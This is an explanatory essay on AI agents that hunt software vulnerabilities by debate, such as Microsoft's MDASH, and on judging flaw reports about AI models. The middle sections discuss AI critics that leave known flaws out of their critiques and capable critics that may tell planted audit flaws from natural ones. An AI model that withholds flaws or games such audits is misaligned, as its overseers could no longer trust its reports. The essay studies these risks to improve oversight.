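In May 2026 Microsoft introduced MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised AI agents that search its code for vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, some agents propose flaws and others argue for and against each one, particularly about whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. Different models take different roles, and a finding gains credibility if the debating agents can't refute it. The system merges duplicates, and further agents then run the software to try to find an input that triggers the flaw.

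Microsoft tested MDASH on a sample driver with 21 planted flaws. The company had never published the driver, so no model should have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false ones. In a test of only 21 flaws, though, this result means the system could still miss up to about 13% of similar ones. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues found with their inserted bugs.

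MDASH also found 27 of 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one part of Windows, and all seven in another. These tests may overstate the system's ability, because Microsoft built the agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, possibly including some of the same ones. Microsoft cautions that results on old flaws do not predict how many new ones the system will find.

The company also uses CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws. The system receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that makes the program crash. MDASH scored 88.45% in May. It had reached 96.5% by June, according to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, but that score counts any crash, including one caused by a flaw other than the one described.

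In eight of the 52 failures, MDASH did not find the intended flaw. In ten, it found the flaw, but the agents that check findings by debate rejected it as false. In the other 34, it could not produce a working proof, for example because the program accepted only complicated file formats or because the crash did not recur in the benchmark's own setup. If MDASH had discarded every finding it couldn't prove, the proof stage would have lost more than three times as many real flaws as the debate.

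One of the ten wrong rejections concerned memory that a program could use after releasing it. The first agent wrote only that there was a risk if some cleanup code released the memory. The checking agents found no way for this to happen and rejected the finding. Microsoft later ran a newer model, GPT-5.5, on the same case, and it identified the line that led to the release, which gave the judge something specific to check.

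CyberGym can't show how often the debating agents accept false findings, because every task contains a real flaw. Of the tests described here, only the one with the sample driver measured false findings, and it covered a single small program. MDASH also relied heavily on running the code, so its results are weak evidence of how well AI debate would perform without that.

### Where triage and AI oversight differ

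Bounty reporters usually gain by reporting flaws and exaggerating them, but an AI critic might also leave flaws out. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, a model estimated how likely each answer was to contain flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticism was. The models' estimates led to better choices than their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The researchers inferred that the models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

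These models may not have been withholding anything, since recognising that something is wrong can be easier than explaining it. But training can also make a critic report less. One version of CriticGPT made fewer false claims after training, but its critiques of code with natural bugs were less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. A critic penalised more for inventing a flaw than for missing one may learn to report little, just as a fee for invalid reports can drive bounty reporters away.

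A withheld flaw is also harder to discover than a wrongly rejected report, because there is no report for an auditor to investigate again. The supervisor has to find the flaw some other way or plant known flaws and see whether the critic reports them. Planting flaws works only if the critic can't tell them from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect whether a person had tampered with code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. A capable critic might therefore report planted flaws more thoroughly than natural ones.

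Bounty reporters are also numerous and compete. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find it. Twenty runs of the same AI model could do equally well if its misses are due to chance. But if the model recognises only one in ten such flaws and misses the rest every time, the 20 runs will find only 10% of them. Using a mixture of models, as MDASH does, only partly solves this problem.

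People can also challenge a verdict. Khalil Shreateh proved Facebook wrong by posting on Mark Zuckerberg's timeline, and curl's reporters can appeal to MITRE. An AI critic whose true criticism is rejected normally can't challenge the verdict unless its developers give it a way to. But the developers have some advantages over a bounty programme. They can run a critic on the same case hundreds of times, have another model argue against it, or change its reward when they discover that it has been bluffing.

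The most important difference may be that people can run software. GPT-5 accepted nearly three quarters of the invalid HackerOne reports when it could only read them, and a working test could have exposed many of the false ones. The DeepMind researchers used mathematics because it at least has correct answers. Nobody can run a legal opinion or a policy proposal. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in such areas. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems with checkable answers.

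### Reports of flaws in AI models

People send AI companies reports of flaws in their models, so the companies already have to judge criticism of output that is hard to test. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They then built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several companies and databases.

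Reproducing a flaw is harder when the software behaves partly at random, as language models usually do. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 2% of the time, a triager who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The triager would have to ask it 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. The flaw could still matter, because a chatbot asked that question a million times a day would give about 20,000 dangerous answers.

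A reporter can also make a rare failure look common without inventing anything. Someone who tries 1,000 questions, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a shocking answer, will see one such answer on average and can send a screenshot of it. A single example is therefore much weaker evidence than a reproducer for ordinary software. The triager needs to know how often the model fails and how many attempts the reporter made.

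Triagers also need to know which model the reporter used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that this means knowing the version, how the reporter accessed the model, and where the reporter was, since laws differ between countries. People can use Claude, for example, on a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. But most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. If the company has since updated the model, the triager may fail to reproduce a flaw that was real when the reporter saw it.

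Asking for more detail can discourage people from reporting. The reporting forms compared ranged from seven questions on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. FLARE-AI has six required questions and uses the early answers to decide which others to show. This should give triagers better information, although the comparison does not measure how accurately companies judge the reports.

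For some flaws, reporters can't safely supply the evidence. If a model produces sexual images of children, a person who keeps or sends them may be breaking the law, whatever their reasons. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. GitGuardian faced a milder version of this problem when it reported leaked keys.

People may agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it was wrong. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows violations of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. One person might report a chatbot for explaining how to pick a lock, while a locksmith might report it for refusing to explain. An implicit policy could support either report, and running the chatbot again would not settle which is right. Curl's maintainers have similar arguments about which bugs are vulnerabilities, but they can usually refer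 to a manual and ask what an attacker would gain.

Companies also differ in which reports they accept. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt-based attack but includes only three in its reward programme. Classifications of harm also differ between systems, so a report written for one may not fit another. If two companies' models share a weakness, one company may accept a report of it and the other reject the same report without either making a factual mistake. One company's verdict is therefore a poor check on another's unless both applied the same standard.
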